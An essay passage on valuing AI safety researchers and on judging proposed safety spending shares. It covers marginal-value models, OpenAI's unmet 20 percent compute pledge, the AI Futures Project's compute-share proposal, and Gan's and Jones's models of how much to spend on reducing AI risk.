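In January 2026, a forum editor asked readers, in effect, whether safety would be better off today if people had followed the 2014 advice more closely. A few answered that the field should have invested more in growth at the expense of research. One said that several good sources of growth had lost their people and money to other projects. These answers are weak evidence, since they come from a handful of volunteers with no comparison group. An early reply to Ord also complicates the question by arguing that interesting research helps to recruit people, and that people who only talk about doing research attract others who like to talk about it. Ord accepted a version of this, saying that some early research may be necessary to give a field academic credibility.

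Another reason for waiting is the expectation that AI will do most safety research just before the deadline. *Additive versus Multiplicative model of AI-assisted research* suggests that people who call present work marginal for this reason may just be short of ideas, though it grants that the reasoning has some logic. It seems to me a weak reason for waiting specifically, because a large amount of late AI labour makes a human researcher-year in 2029 just as small a part of the total as one in 2026.

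In one model, funders who can spread their money over many years do best by spending at least 5 percent of their capital a year on AI risk, and up to 35 percent with some inputs. The modellers estimated that funders actually spend 3 percent at most. In most cases the best schedule did only 5 to 15 percent better than spending the interest, which is a small gain compared with the other uncertainties here. An economist who reviewed the model also found errors large enough to make its numbers unreliable. For example, the value of late spending depended on the unit the modellers used for money.

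### Unusual people and neglected problems

The calculations so far are for an average researcher. Someone who does the work of five average researchers adds about five times as much, or 0.21 points at m = 1, because five is small compared with 600. The safety field would have to grow to about three and a half times its size to reduce the value of an extra researcher by the same factor.

One model posted on the Effective Altruism Forum assumes that 10 percent of safety professionals account for 90 percent of the impact. In a field of 350 people who together reduce the risk of extinction by 10 percentage points, the average person then contributes 0.0286 points, while the median person contributes 0.0031, about a ninth as much. Even someone at the 90th percentile falls slightly short of the average. This distribution is an assumption, not a measurement. Hazem cites data on publishing from a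 1989 study of Norwegian universities. The most productive fifth of tenured staff produced half of the output, or 2.5 times the average each, and the less productive half produced about 15 percent of it, or 0.3 times the average each. This spread is wide but far narrower than the model's. It may also understate differences in importance, since counting publications gives a breakthrough the same weight as a minor result.

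The average is the right starting point for someone who knows nothing about where she will fall in the distribution, since she is as likely as anyone to be one of the rare people who matter most. Few applicants are in that position, because published research or a place on a leading doctoral programme is already some evidence of where they will fall. If the 90/10 assumption is roughly right, learning whether an applicant is likely to be in the top tenth is far more useful to a funder than learning how many people OpenAI hired last year.

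Choosing a neglected line of work can have a similar effect. Suppose 20 of the 600 safety researchers work on one problem, and 1 percent more effort on it does as much good as 0.1 percent more effort across the whole field. The problem then has 10 percent of the field's importance but only 3.3 percent of its people, so the next person to join is worth three times the field's average. If the problem has only 1 percent of the importance, the next person is worth less than a third of the average. In general, the value of joining a problem, relative to the field's average, is the problem's share of the importance divided by its share of the people. The number of capabilities researchers doesn't affect this ratio, unless some lines of work depend more than others on how soon AI arrives.

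A field's small size is by itself weak evidence that it deserves more people. A critic of how 80,000 Hours compares causes pointed out that an entrepreneur wouldn't avoid an industry just because it had received a large injection of cash. The critic also described problems that yield almost nothing until the last piece is in place. If such a problem needs a fixed amount of work, every hour contributes equally, and earlier workers haven't used up the best opportunities. A funder should then ask whether enough people will join to finish the work, which may favour a line of work that already has forty people over one that has two.

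### What published career models get right and wrong

Several people have tried to calculate the value of a career in AI safety. Users of an interactive tool from around 2015 entered their estimates of the total existential risk from AI, the size of the research community by the time risky systems arrived, and the share of bad outcomes that doubling the community would prevent. One user said this replaced one question he couldn't answer with two. Still, the last input is sensible because it measures the effect of a change in the field's size rather than everything the field has achieved.

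A table posted on the Effective Altruism Forum in 2022 started from an assumed 10 percent chance that the alignment community would avert a disaster in the scenarios where its work mattered. Its author divided that chance by the number of people in the community. A commenter objected that this gives the average value of a researcher, not the marginal value, since 500 people probably have well over half the chance of success that 1,000 people have. The author agreed and added a correction based on how much of the benefit would remain if the community were half its size. In the correction, each additional researcher is worth a fixed percentage less than the one before.

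The marginal researcher's estimated value depends on the choice of curve. If half the community would achieve 70 percent of the benefit, the marginal researcher is worth 38 percent of the average under an exponential curve and 51 percent under a power law, the type of curve behind λ. If half the community would achieve 90 percent, the figures are 5 and 15 percent. The exponential curve gives lower values because it implies that the field will more or less run out of useful things to do, which few people in AI safety believe. The power law seems the better default, but either is a large improvement on using the average.

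Another reader of the table thought the correction was nitpicking, because nobody can write down a believable production function for talent. He gave the example of Chris Olah, a leading interpretability researcher, who might be a hundred times better than anyone else and still have no chance of solving the problem alone, while an organisation of such people might solve it. This is a fair objection to any smooth curve, including the one used above. But it doesn't justify using the average, which assumes that the first researcher and the thousandth add the same amount.

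The commenter who proposed the correction also suggested that each doubling of cumulative effort might reduce risk by 5 to 10 percent. Starting from a P of 0.5, that corresponds to an m of 0.15 to 0.30. The illustration with m at 0.2 falls within that range, while m at 1 is very optimistic by comparison. Nobody has measured this number, and later models have copied it from the forum comment.

Hazem uses the bottom of that range, 5 percent, to calculate the effect of a university student who would work for 3.6 years before AGI. Adjusted for inexperience, those years equal 1.7 years of work by an average researcher, in a field that will have done about 15,000 researcher-years. Hazem then counts only 30 percent of the result because someone else might have filled the post. If the risk of catastrophe is 50 percent, as in the illustration, such a career lowers it by about 0.00013 percentage points,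 roughly 1/330 of the 0.042 points at m = 1.

Most of this gap comes from what each calculation counts. The student adds 1 part in 8,800 to the field's accumulated work, whereas the illustrative researcher adds 1 part in 600 to its staff, with no delay or apprenticeship. This difference accounts for a factor of 15. Weaker returns to effort account for a factor of about 7, and replaceability for a factor of 3.3. People who quote very different values for a safety career may therefore disagree less about AI than they seem to.

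Hazem's published totals are not usable, as the author now says. Hazem credited the default 0.75 percent risk of catastrophe to a forecasting group, Samotsvety, whose 2022 estimate was actually 25 percent. The evidence on replaceability is also doubtful. Hazem notes that applications to MATS, a large training programme for safety researchers, were growing 1.8-fold a year while the number of working researchers grew 1.25-fold, and takes this as a sign that posts might otherwise stay empty. To me it looks more like evidence that a programme can easily replace an applicant it loses, unless most of the new applicants are unsuitable.

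A simpler model posted on the forum shows how quickly such figures go out of date. It assumed that risk falls with the logarithm of the workforce, by a total of 20 percentage points once the field reaches an ideal size of 100,000. With a workforce of 350, one more career reduced risk by 0.005 points. With the 2025 count of 600 technical staff, the reduction is 0.003 points, and with all 1,100 safety staff it is 0.0016. Changing only the headcount therefore lowers the estimate by up to two-thirds.

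Other models measure research output instead of P. *Cost-effectiveness of student programs for AI safety research* multiplies a participant's ability by her productivity, the relevance of her topic and the chance that she stays in AI, then adds this up over a career, discounting later years by 20 percent a year. This rate is close to the 17 percent that follows from the growth of the field, and the reasoning is similar, since an early researcher joins a smaller subfield and can do more to steer it. At 20 percent, ten years of work count as about 4.5, a three-year delay before starting halves the value, and one research year now is worth about six research years eight years later. Someone who thinks research will instead become 20 percent more valuable each year, because better models will be available to study, would trade one research year now for 0.23 of a year eight years later. This disagreement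 can reverse the ranking of student and professional programmes.

Almost all of these models assume that safety research helps. In the discussion of Hazem's model, Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the field's founders, replied that the whole difficulty is getting the sign of the effect right, because even worthless work distracts people and exaggerated results encourage false hope. Another reader thought that much past safety research had done harm by making AI easier to sell. If there is a 10 percent chance that doubling the safety field raises risk by as much as it would otherwise have lowered it, the expected benefit falls by a fifth. At 50 percent, the expected benefit is zero whatever the size of the field.

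### A short procedure

A funder can do the whole calculation on one page.

1. Estimate P, and ask what P would be if the safety field were twice as large. If it would rise from 0.50 to 0.535, the odds rise by 15 percent and m is 0.2.
2. Count the safety researchers, S, and work out mP(1 − P)/S. For a neglected problem, multiply by its share of the importance divided by its share of the people.
3. Multiply by the candidate's productivity relative to the average, and by the chance that the work wouldn't happen without her.
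4. Subtract something for companies that respond by taking more risk or doing less safety work themselves, and for any unusual help she would give to capabilities.
5. If she would start later, adjust for the growth of the field and for how much better aimed her work would be by then.

C affects the result only through P and the time left in step 5, so it has no step of its own. For example, a candidate might be twice as productive as average, with a 40 percent chance that nobody else would do her work. With m at 0.2, P at 0.5 and S at 600, she adds 0.0047 percentage points, or about 1 chance in 21,000, after a 30 percent deduction for companies' responses. If C doubles to 60,000, her contribution falls by half of one percent.

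The result is most sensitive to m and to the candidate's productivity. Plausible values of m run from about 0.15 to 1, a factor of nearly 7. In the model with the 90/10 assumption, a researcher at the 90th percentile contributes 19 times as much as one at the 10th. Varying P between 0.1 and 0.9 changes the result by a factor of 2.8 at most. P becomes the most important input only for a funder who is nearly certain of the outcome. Hazem cites expert forecasters who put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 0.38 percent. If that is the only outcome the funder wants to prevent, the next researcher is worth about 1/66 as much as at even odds.

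## Judging a proposed ratio or share as a target

A funder can work out the value of each hire separately, but governments and company boards usually want a simpler rule, such as a minimum share of the budget for safety. A minimum share is hard to interpret because its effect depends on what it is a share of, who has to meet it and what they cut to do so.

### Three proposed shares

The most ambitious call for funding is in *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (Bengio, Hinton and colleagues, 2023; final version in *Science*, May 2024). It calls on major technology companies and public funders to spend at least a third of their AI research and development (R&D) budgets on safety and ethical use. Eligible work includes interpretability, tests for dangerous capabilities and defences against AI-enabled attacks, but also research on reducing bias, which a count of people working on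 severe harm would leave out. The paper describes a third as "comparable to their funding for AI capabilities". That is accurate only if capabilities research also takes about a third of the budget and something else takes the remainder. If the rest all goes to capabilities research, the ratio of safety to capabilities spending is 1 to 2.

OpenAI made the best-known promise by a company in 2023, when it pledged 20 percent of the compute it had secured by then, over four years, to aligning superintelligent AI. Less than a year later, the team responsible, Superalignment, no longer existed. Fortune (2024) reported, from about six people familiar with the team, that OpenAI never provided the promised compute and that its leaders repeatedly turned down the team's requests for chips, although the team's total never came close to 20 percent. Quartz reported that, according to one of these people,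 OpenAI hadn't made clear whether it meant 20 percent in each of the four years or 5 percent a year.

Even if OpenAI had kept the promise, safety's share of its compute would have shrunk quickly, because the pledge covered a fixed amount while OpenAI's total compute grew about fourfold a year in 2024 and 2025. As an illustration, if the compute it had secured in 2023 was what it was then running, a fifth of that would be 5 percent of the total after one year of such growth and 1.25 percent after two. On the less generous reading, the share would be about 0.3 percent after two years.

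The strictest proposal is in *How to pace the US frontier* (2026), by the AI Futures Project, a group of AI forecasters. It suggests that the US government require AI companies to use at least 70 percent of their compute to serve outside customers and at least 25 percent for safety research whose results they publish, which leaves at most 5 percent for capabilities research. The safety minimum would start at about 5 percent, low enough to do little harm if companies in effect spent it all on capabilities, and would rise once auditors had learned how to enforce it. Companies could also donate the safety compute to safety non-profits.

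| Proposal | Share for safety | Share of what | Safety to capabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bengio and colleagues | at least a third | AI R&D budgets | 1 to 2, if the rest is capabilities research |
| OpenAI's pledge | 20% | compute secured by 2023, over four years | unclear |
| AI Futures Project | at least 25% | all compute | 5 to 1, with 70% for customers |

A quarter of all compute can be a larger share than a third of an R&D budget. If customers use 70 percent of compute, a quarter of the total is 83 percent of research compute, about 14 times the share that Anthropic reported for one week in July 2026. The 70 and 25 percent are examples, and none of the three figures, including the one-third, comes with a calculation that favours it over somewhat higher or lower numbers.

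### What a larger safety share buys

Gan's model of compute allocation includes such a calculation, though only for an assumed scenario. It covers the period between an AI that fully automates software engineering and one that outperforms top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. A lab's compute doubles every six months. At full speed, the lab uses 50 percent of it for capabilities research, 5 percent for safety research and 45 percent for customers. The period then lasts 18 months and has a 75 percent chance of ending in an irreversible loss of human control over AI.

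Safety research builds knowledge that reduces the hazard of every later model. At the normal 5 percent share, half of this learning needs no dedicated compute, since the lab can learn a lot from the models it already has in use. The other half grows with the square root of safety's share, s. Relative to its normal speed, the lab learns at the rate

½ + ½√(s/5%)

| Safety's share of all compute | Speed of learning |
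|---|---|
| 5% | 1 |
| 10% | 1.21 |
| 18% (a third of research compute) | 1.46 |
| 25% | 1.62 |
| 100% | 2.74 |

Doubling safety's share therefore speeds up learning by only about a fifth. If a lab raised safety's share from the starting allocation to a third of its research compute, in line with the target set by Bengio and colleagues, it would learn 46 percent faster. These figures also assume that learning depends on safety's share of compute and not on the amount, which favours share targets. In the model, a lab with ten times as many chips learns no faster if safety's share stays the same.

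Gan then asks how much safety a regulator can get if customers may lose at most 11.5 percent of the services they would receive during the 18 months, or about 2.1 months' worth. If safety's share of compute has to stay constant, it can rise to 14.8 percent, with the whole increase coming from compute that would have served customers. The probability of catastrophe then falls from 75 to 58 percent. If the share can vary, the best rule starts with more than a third of compute in safety and returns to 5 percent halfway through the development of capabilities. Customers lose the same amount of service, and the probability falls to 51 percent.

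Safety work is more worthwhile early than late for two reasons. Early work reduces nearly all of the danger, whereas late work reduces only what remains. Early work also takes fewer services away from customers, because each percentage point of compute provides less while the lab's compute and its models' quality are still low. If the starting probability is 25 percent instead of 75, the same policy reduces it to 14 percent. In both cases it cuts the cumulative hazard by about 49 percent.

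In the second half of the front-loaded plan, the ratio of safety to capabilities compute is 1 to 10, the same as in a lab with no policy. An inspector who measured the ratio only then would conclude that the lab had done nothing for safety. A lab with a constant 14.8 percent would look much better to that inspector, even though it carries more risk than the front-loaded plan.

The AI Futures Project also argues against constant shares, but for nearly the opposite reason. Restricting capabilities research to a constant percentage of compute adds most of the extra time while AI is still less capable. The forecasters would prefer to have that time later, when the danger is greater and more capable AI systems can help with alignment and governance. Gan's baseline assumes that a month of safety research is equally productive at every level of capability. He calculates that safety's compute should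 grow relative to customers' only if that productivity rises more than 3.2-fold over the period. So the best timing depends largely on how much better AI models will make safety research, and a regulator who fixes one share for the whole period can't take that into account.

The probabilities are judgments. The AI Futures Project put the risk at 75 percent for a full-speed takeoff and about 40 percent under careful regulation "for the sake of example", and said it was highly uncertain. Gan assumes safety research is quite productive, enough that a 12-month pause at the start lowers the risk from 75 to 40 percent. The three starting shares and the square root are assumptions too. The model is useful for comparing policies under the same assumptions, but its fall in risk from 75 to 51 percent isn't evidence that a real lab could achieve the same reduction.

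### When capabilities research should pay

A minimum safety share of compute doesn't specify whether a lab should take that compute from customers or from capabilities research. Safety research gets the same number of chips either way, but the side effects differ.

In Gan's baseline, each percentage point of compute moved from capabilities research to safety delays the end of the period by about three days. The delay gives safety research more time but prolongs exposure to existing models. On balance, taking a point from capabilities research cuts the hazard 25 percent more than taking it from customers. But it also delays better models and the date when customers can have the compute that capabilities research no longer needs.

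The loss from that second delay depends on whether customers can use the freed compute. If they can use all of it at once, taking compute from customers removes about a third more hazard per unit of services lost than taking it from capabilities research. If they can't use any of it, taking it from capabilities research removes about a third more. The two are equal when customers end up with 63.5 percent of compute.

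The extra compute should also come from capabilities research when the regulator wants a lot more safety. The less compute customers have left, the more each further cut hurts them. Once the regulator accepts a loss of more than about 30 percent of services, taking more compute from capabilities research does less harm than taking it from customers, even if customers could use everything the research frees. The same is true if capabilities research already takes more than 64 percent of compute, because giving up one percentage point then causes less delay. Gan concludes from this that Anthropic's extra safety compute should come from capabilities research. However, his figure for Anthropic's research share includes free users and internal use, so the true share could be below 64 percent.

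The answer reverses if safety research is less than about 16 percent as productive as in the baseline. The longer exposure to existing models then outweighs the extra learning, and taking compute from capabilities reduces the hazard less than taking it from customers.

The safety-to-capabilities ratio rises by almost the same amount whether safety's extra share comes from customers or from capabilities. If safety has 5 percent and capabilities has 50 percent, moving one percentage point to safety from customers raises the ratio from 10 to 12 percent, and moving it from capabilities raises the ratio to 12.2 percent. A regulator who wants capabilities research to slow down therefore has to require that separately, as the AI Futures Project does with its minimum for customers.

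### What spillovers change

Some safety research also advances capabilities. To test how much this matters, Gan considers 13 versions of how safety research might work and has a regulator choose a rule that sets fixed shares before learning which version is true. In the ten versions where safety research doesn't advance capabilities, the chosen rule leaves the probability of catastrophe at most 0.28 percentage points higher than the best rule from the same set. The regulator loses little by not knowing how productive safety research is, because the ranking of the rules hardly changes.

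Spillovers raise the largest gap to 5.9 points in the main case. When safety work speeds up capabilities, customers get better models sooner and lose less than the regulator expected. A regulator who had known this could have required more safety. The gap would close if the regulator found out whether spillovers exist, but would stay at 5.9 points if it instead found out whether safety research is unproductive.

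Auditors should therefore examine what a company's safety work contributes to its next model before arguing whether the share should be 15 or 20 percent. The result covers only constant shares and 13 invented cases, but auditors could begin checking for these spillovers now.

### Spending until the benefit equals the cost

A target doesn't have to involve capabilities at all. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?*, treats safety as a purchase. People divide their income between consumption and reducing a one-off risk of extinction. They should keep spending on safety until the last dollar reduces the risk by just enough to be worth the consumption they give up. If s is the fraction of income they spend on safety, this condition becomes

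s/(1 − s) = elasticity × risk × value of life

The elasticity is the percentage fall in the risk from 1 percent more spending. The value of life is in years of consumption. US agencies value a life at about $10 million, and average consumption is about $56,000 a year, which gives roughly 180. For the other two terms Jones uses an elasticity of 0.01 and a risk of 1 percent, both of which he considers cautious:

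0.01 × 1% × 180 = 1.8%

So a country should spend at least about 1.8 percent of its income on reducing the risk, even if it gives no weight to future generations.

The full model gives much larger numbers. In the baseline, spending can eliminate at most half of a 1 percent extinction risk, and spending a year's GDP would remove half of that avoidable part. The danger arrives in ten years, and the best policy is to spend 15.8 percent of GDP a year until then, or about 1.6 years of GDP in total. That removes two-thirds of the avoidable risk and leaves a 0.67 percent chance of extinction.

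| Change from the baseline | Best yearly share of GDP |
|---|---|
| None | 15.8% |
| Risk is 0.5% | 8.3% |
| Risk is 2% | 23.2% |
| Danger arrives in 5 years | 16.9% |
| Danger arrives in 20 years | 10.2% |
| Only a fifth of the risk is avoidable | 5.9% |
| A year's GDP removes a fifth of the avoidable risk | 7.2% |
| A year's GDP removes four-fifths of it | 12.5% |

The number of capabilities researchers, C, is not in the formula, so it can matter only by changing one of the inputs. If doubling C doubled the risk, the best level of spending would rise by 47 percent, from 15.8 to 23.2 percent of GDP, whereas a fixed ratio would require spending to double. If doubling C instead halved the time left, the best level would rise only to 16.9 percent of GDP a year, and total spending over the period would fall by almost half.

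More effective spending can also lower the best share, as the last row shows, because it takes less spending to remove most of the avoidable risk. A society that meets a high target may therefore be making up for poor research.

The results depend heavily on how much spending reduces the risk, which nobody knows. Jones ran the model 10 million times with inputs drawn from wide ranges. The best share averaged 8.1 percent and was at least 1 percent in 65 percent of runs. In 33 percent of runs the best share was zero, usually because the risk was small and spending did little to reduce it. Making spending one-fifth as effective as in the baseline is enough to bring the best share to zero.

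These shares also don't translate into a headcount. Spending in this model covers anything that reduces the risk, so much of the money could go to better cybersecurity or defences against engineered viruses. One percent of US GDP is about $290 billion a year. If a safety researcher costs $500,000 a year, for illustration, that would pay for 580,000 people, more than 500 times the 2025 count, and they would duplicate a great deal of one another's work.

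Growiec and Prettner ask a different question and reach even higher figures. They calculate what share of its consumption humanity would give up, every year forever, to eliminate the risk completely. The share is 87.5 percent for a 10 percent chance of immediate extinction, and at least 10 percent for a 1 percent chance of extinction now and another 1 percent in 50 years. They compare this with the tiny sums spent on AI safety and call the underinvestment "colossal".

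Growiec and Prettner's conclusion may be right, but the comparison doesn't establish it. A patient might pay $100,000 for a certain cure but not pay the same for a trial with a 1 percent chance of finding one. Growiec and Prettner estimate what the cure is worth, but a spending target must also account for the chance that the trial works, as the formula from Jones does.

The result also varies greatly with people's attitude to risk. Suppose advanced AI would raise economic growth to 30 percent a year and people discount the future at 3 percent. At what Growiec and Prettner consider a realistic degree of risk aversion, a planner should accept at most a 0.28 percent chance of immediate extinction for that growth. The limit rises to 45 percent if risk aversion is slightly lower and falls to about 0.001 percent if it is slightly higher.

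### Why people still want a ratio

Unlike these formulas, a share is easy for anyone to understand, and outsiders can tell when a company has missed it by a wide margin. *Fortune* could report a shortfall at OpenAI only because OpenAI had named a figure. If the company had promised "substantial resources", the Superalignment team would have had the same trouble getting chips but no specific commitment to cite.

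A common minimum also helps companies that would like to do more. A lab that moves a fifth of its compute from capabilities to safety on its own may fall behind its rivals, but a rule for everyone removes much of that disadvantage. A uniform percentage also leaves officials little room for favouritism. The AI Futures Project worries that a government could use subjective risk assessments to punish a company it dislikes, and thinks that cheating on a compute rule would be easier to catch.

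A target set as a share also adjusts automatically as the industry grows. If a company spends $1 billion on compute this year and $4 billion next year, a fixed $100 million for safety falls from 10 to 2.5 percent of compute spending. Regulators who set amounts in dollars would have to keep revising them.

A fixed headcount ratio probably requires too much growth in safety, since about 11 percent more safety researchers might be enough to offset a doubling of C. It would still be a reasonable rule for someone who suspects that there are far too few safety researchers and wants to keep the shortfall from growing until better estimates are available.

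### Meeting the target without reducing the risk

The easiest way for a company to meet a target share for safety is to relabel capabilities research as safety research. Regulators would struggle to tell the two apart, so the AI Futures Project would have auditors check that the company publishes all results and nearly all code from its safety compute, rather than ask them to classify the research. A company that used this compute for capabilities would pay the full cost but share the benefit with every competitor.

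Required publication should deter cheating by a company that cares mainly about its lead, but it is a weaker deterrent for one that simply wants better products. If the law requires a company to spend the compute on published work, its costs are the same whichever experiment it runs. To use invented figures, suppose a capabilities experiment is worth $15 million to the company if it stays secret and $4 million if it is published, while a safety experiment is worth $1 million. Publication removes most of the benefit of cheating, but the company still prefers the capabilities experiment. The forecasters themselves assume that safety compute would advance capabilities as much as another 5 percent of all compute would. Since their plan leaves only 5 percent for capabilities, this would double the effective compute for capabilities.

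A company that has to release its code may also keep its best models and methods out of its safety experiments, which makes the results less relevant to the systems people worry about. The AI Futures Project would allow exceptions for code that reveals a model's design, and let researchers ask auditors for further exceptions. Its alternative is to keep the research private and have auditors estimate how much the company would gain from any capabilities insights in it.

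A company could get around the minimum for customers, for example by selling compute to an outside firm that uses it to generate training data, then buying the data back. The proposal would ban companies from buying AI-generated data or training on their customers' data. Enforcing the ban would require auditors with the same access as employees, and protection for whistleblowers.

Headcounts are even easier to change. Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team* reports that the company moved the team's seven employees to other teams. That team promoted the company's mission and may not have done much technical safety research, but a count of safety staff by team would drop by seven without anyone leaving, and renaming a product team could raise it again.

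A field can also meet a target honestly and gain little. Suppose it has 500 safety researchers and 9,500 capabilities researchers, and a government wants safety's share to rise from 5 to 10 percent. The field could reach that share by hiring 556 safety researchers or by losing 5,000 capabilities researchers. With a deadline elasticity of 0.15, the hires increase the safety work done before the deadline by 111 percent, while the cuts increase it by only 12 percent. The two increases would be equal only if the elasticity were 1. Cutting capabilities research may have other benefits, especially if it eases a race between companies, but a regulator can't tell these cases apart from the ratio alone.

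New hires also differ in value. A company that has to fill 50 safety posts by December will choose projects that absorb people quickly, and those often have plenty of people already. Choosing a neglected problem or a more experienced researcher doesn't count extra toward the target. The target may even discourage a manager from replacing ten weak projects with three good ones, since that would lower the share.

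### Checking a proposed target

Many of these problems are visible in a proposal's wording. The table applies five basic checks to the three targets.

| Check | Bengio and colleagues | OpenAI's pledge | AI Futures Project |
|---|---|---|---|
| What is it a share of? | AI R&D budgets | Compute secured by 2023 | All compute |
| Over what period? | Not stated | Four years, at an unclear rate | Mainly from the full automation of coding, with trials now |
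| Who decides what counts? | Not stated | OpenAI | Outside auditors, helped by publication |
| What gives way? | Not stated | Not stated | Capabilities research |
| What if a company misses it? | No penalty stated | No penalty reported | Government penalties, not yet specified |

The third proposal does best because its terms are the most complete, not because 25 percent is the right number. From the starting point in Gan's model, it would cut the share of compute for capabilities from 50 to 5 percent and raise the shares for customers by 25 points and safety by 20. Most of its effect on when advanced AI arrives would therefore come from the capabilities cut, which critics and supporters would miss if they discussed only the safety share.

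A regulator should also ask the company what it would do with the next 5 percent of compute or the next 20 researchers. The company should be able to name the projects, explain why nobody else is doing them and say what it would stop doing to make room. If it can't name worthwhile projects, raising the share will probably produce relabelled or duplicated work, and the money might do more good outside the company.

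Finally, the target needs a date or trigger for review, and it should state what evidence would change it. A permanent percentage is wrong if early safety work is the most valuable, because the share should then start high and fall. It is also wrong if better models make safety research much more productive, because more of the work should then come later.

### What to track instead

Gan lists four things to measure: how much compute goes to research; how much compute customers use and how much sits idle; the progress of capabilities; and how much particular kinds of safety work reduce the hazard. The first two are largely accounting. For the third, the AI Futures Project suggests a general index of capabilities with some private tests that companies can't train for. The fourth is the hardest and the most valuable, because without it nobody can tell whether spending on a safety programme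 is productive. Regular trials on models with planted faults would be a first step towards measuring it.

Regulators could also tie safety requirements to what AI systems can do, which Bengio and colleagues suggest alongside their one-third target. Companies would make "if-then" commitments to take specific protective measures if a model shows a particular dangerous ability. For the most powerful models, they would have to present a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the risk is acceptable. These requirements become stricter when capabilities advance quickly and relax when they don't, regardless of how many researchers work in either field.

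The Institute for Progress, a think tank, applied the same idea in 2026 to AI systems that do AI research. The first step in its proposal is to identify which automated research activities are likely to cause severe risks. If a company passed a threshold for one of them, the government would encourage it to move compute and staff to safety research, to making society more resilient or to spreading existing AI more widely. Until then, companies would publish information on how far they had automated their research. This avoids diverting resources before there is a clear danger, but the thresholds don't exist yet, and if research speeds up suddenly, a company could pass one before anyone has agreed on it.

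A more direct option is to limit the risk. In the AI Futures Project's example, several outside assessors would estimate the danger from each company, and the company would have to keep it below about 1 percent a month. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) compares such a ceiling with fixed shares. Fixed shares determine when each capability arrives, but the risk then depends on how well safety research works, while a ceiling limits the risk and leaves the delay uncertain. To enforce shares, an inspector has to classify compute. A ceiling requires someone to estimate the chance of a catastrophe that has never happened, under pressure from companies that want a low estimate.

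A government that promises both low risk and a short delay may be unable to deliver both. In Gan's scenario, the last model would be about 57 times too dangerous without any safety research, so safety research has to halve the hazard almost six times. If the lab puts all of its compute into safety, each halving takes 2.9 months and the full reduction takes about 17. The lab has at most 30 months (the normal 18 plus a year's delay), and it needs some of that time and compute to develop the model. If safety research is less than 57 percent as productive as Gan assumes, the lab can't meet both limits however it divides its compute, so a regulator would need to estimate that productivity before setting either limit.
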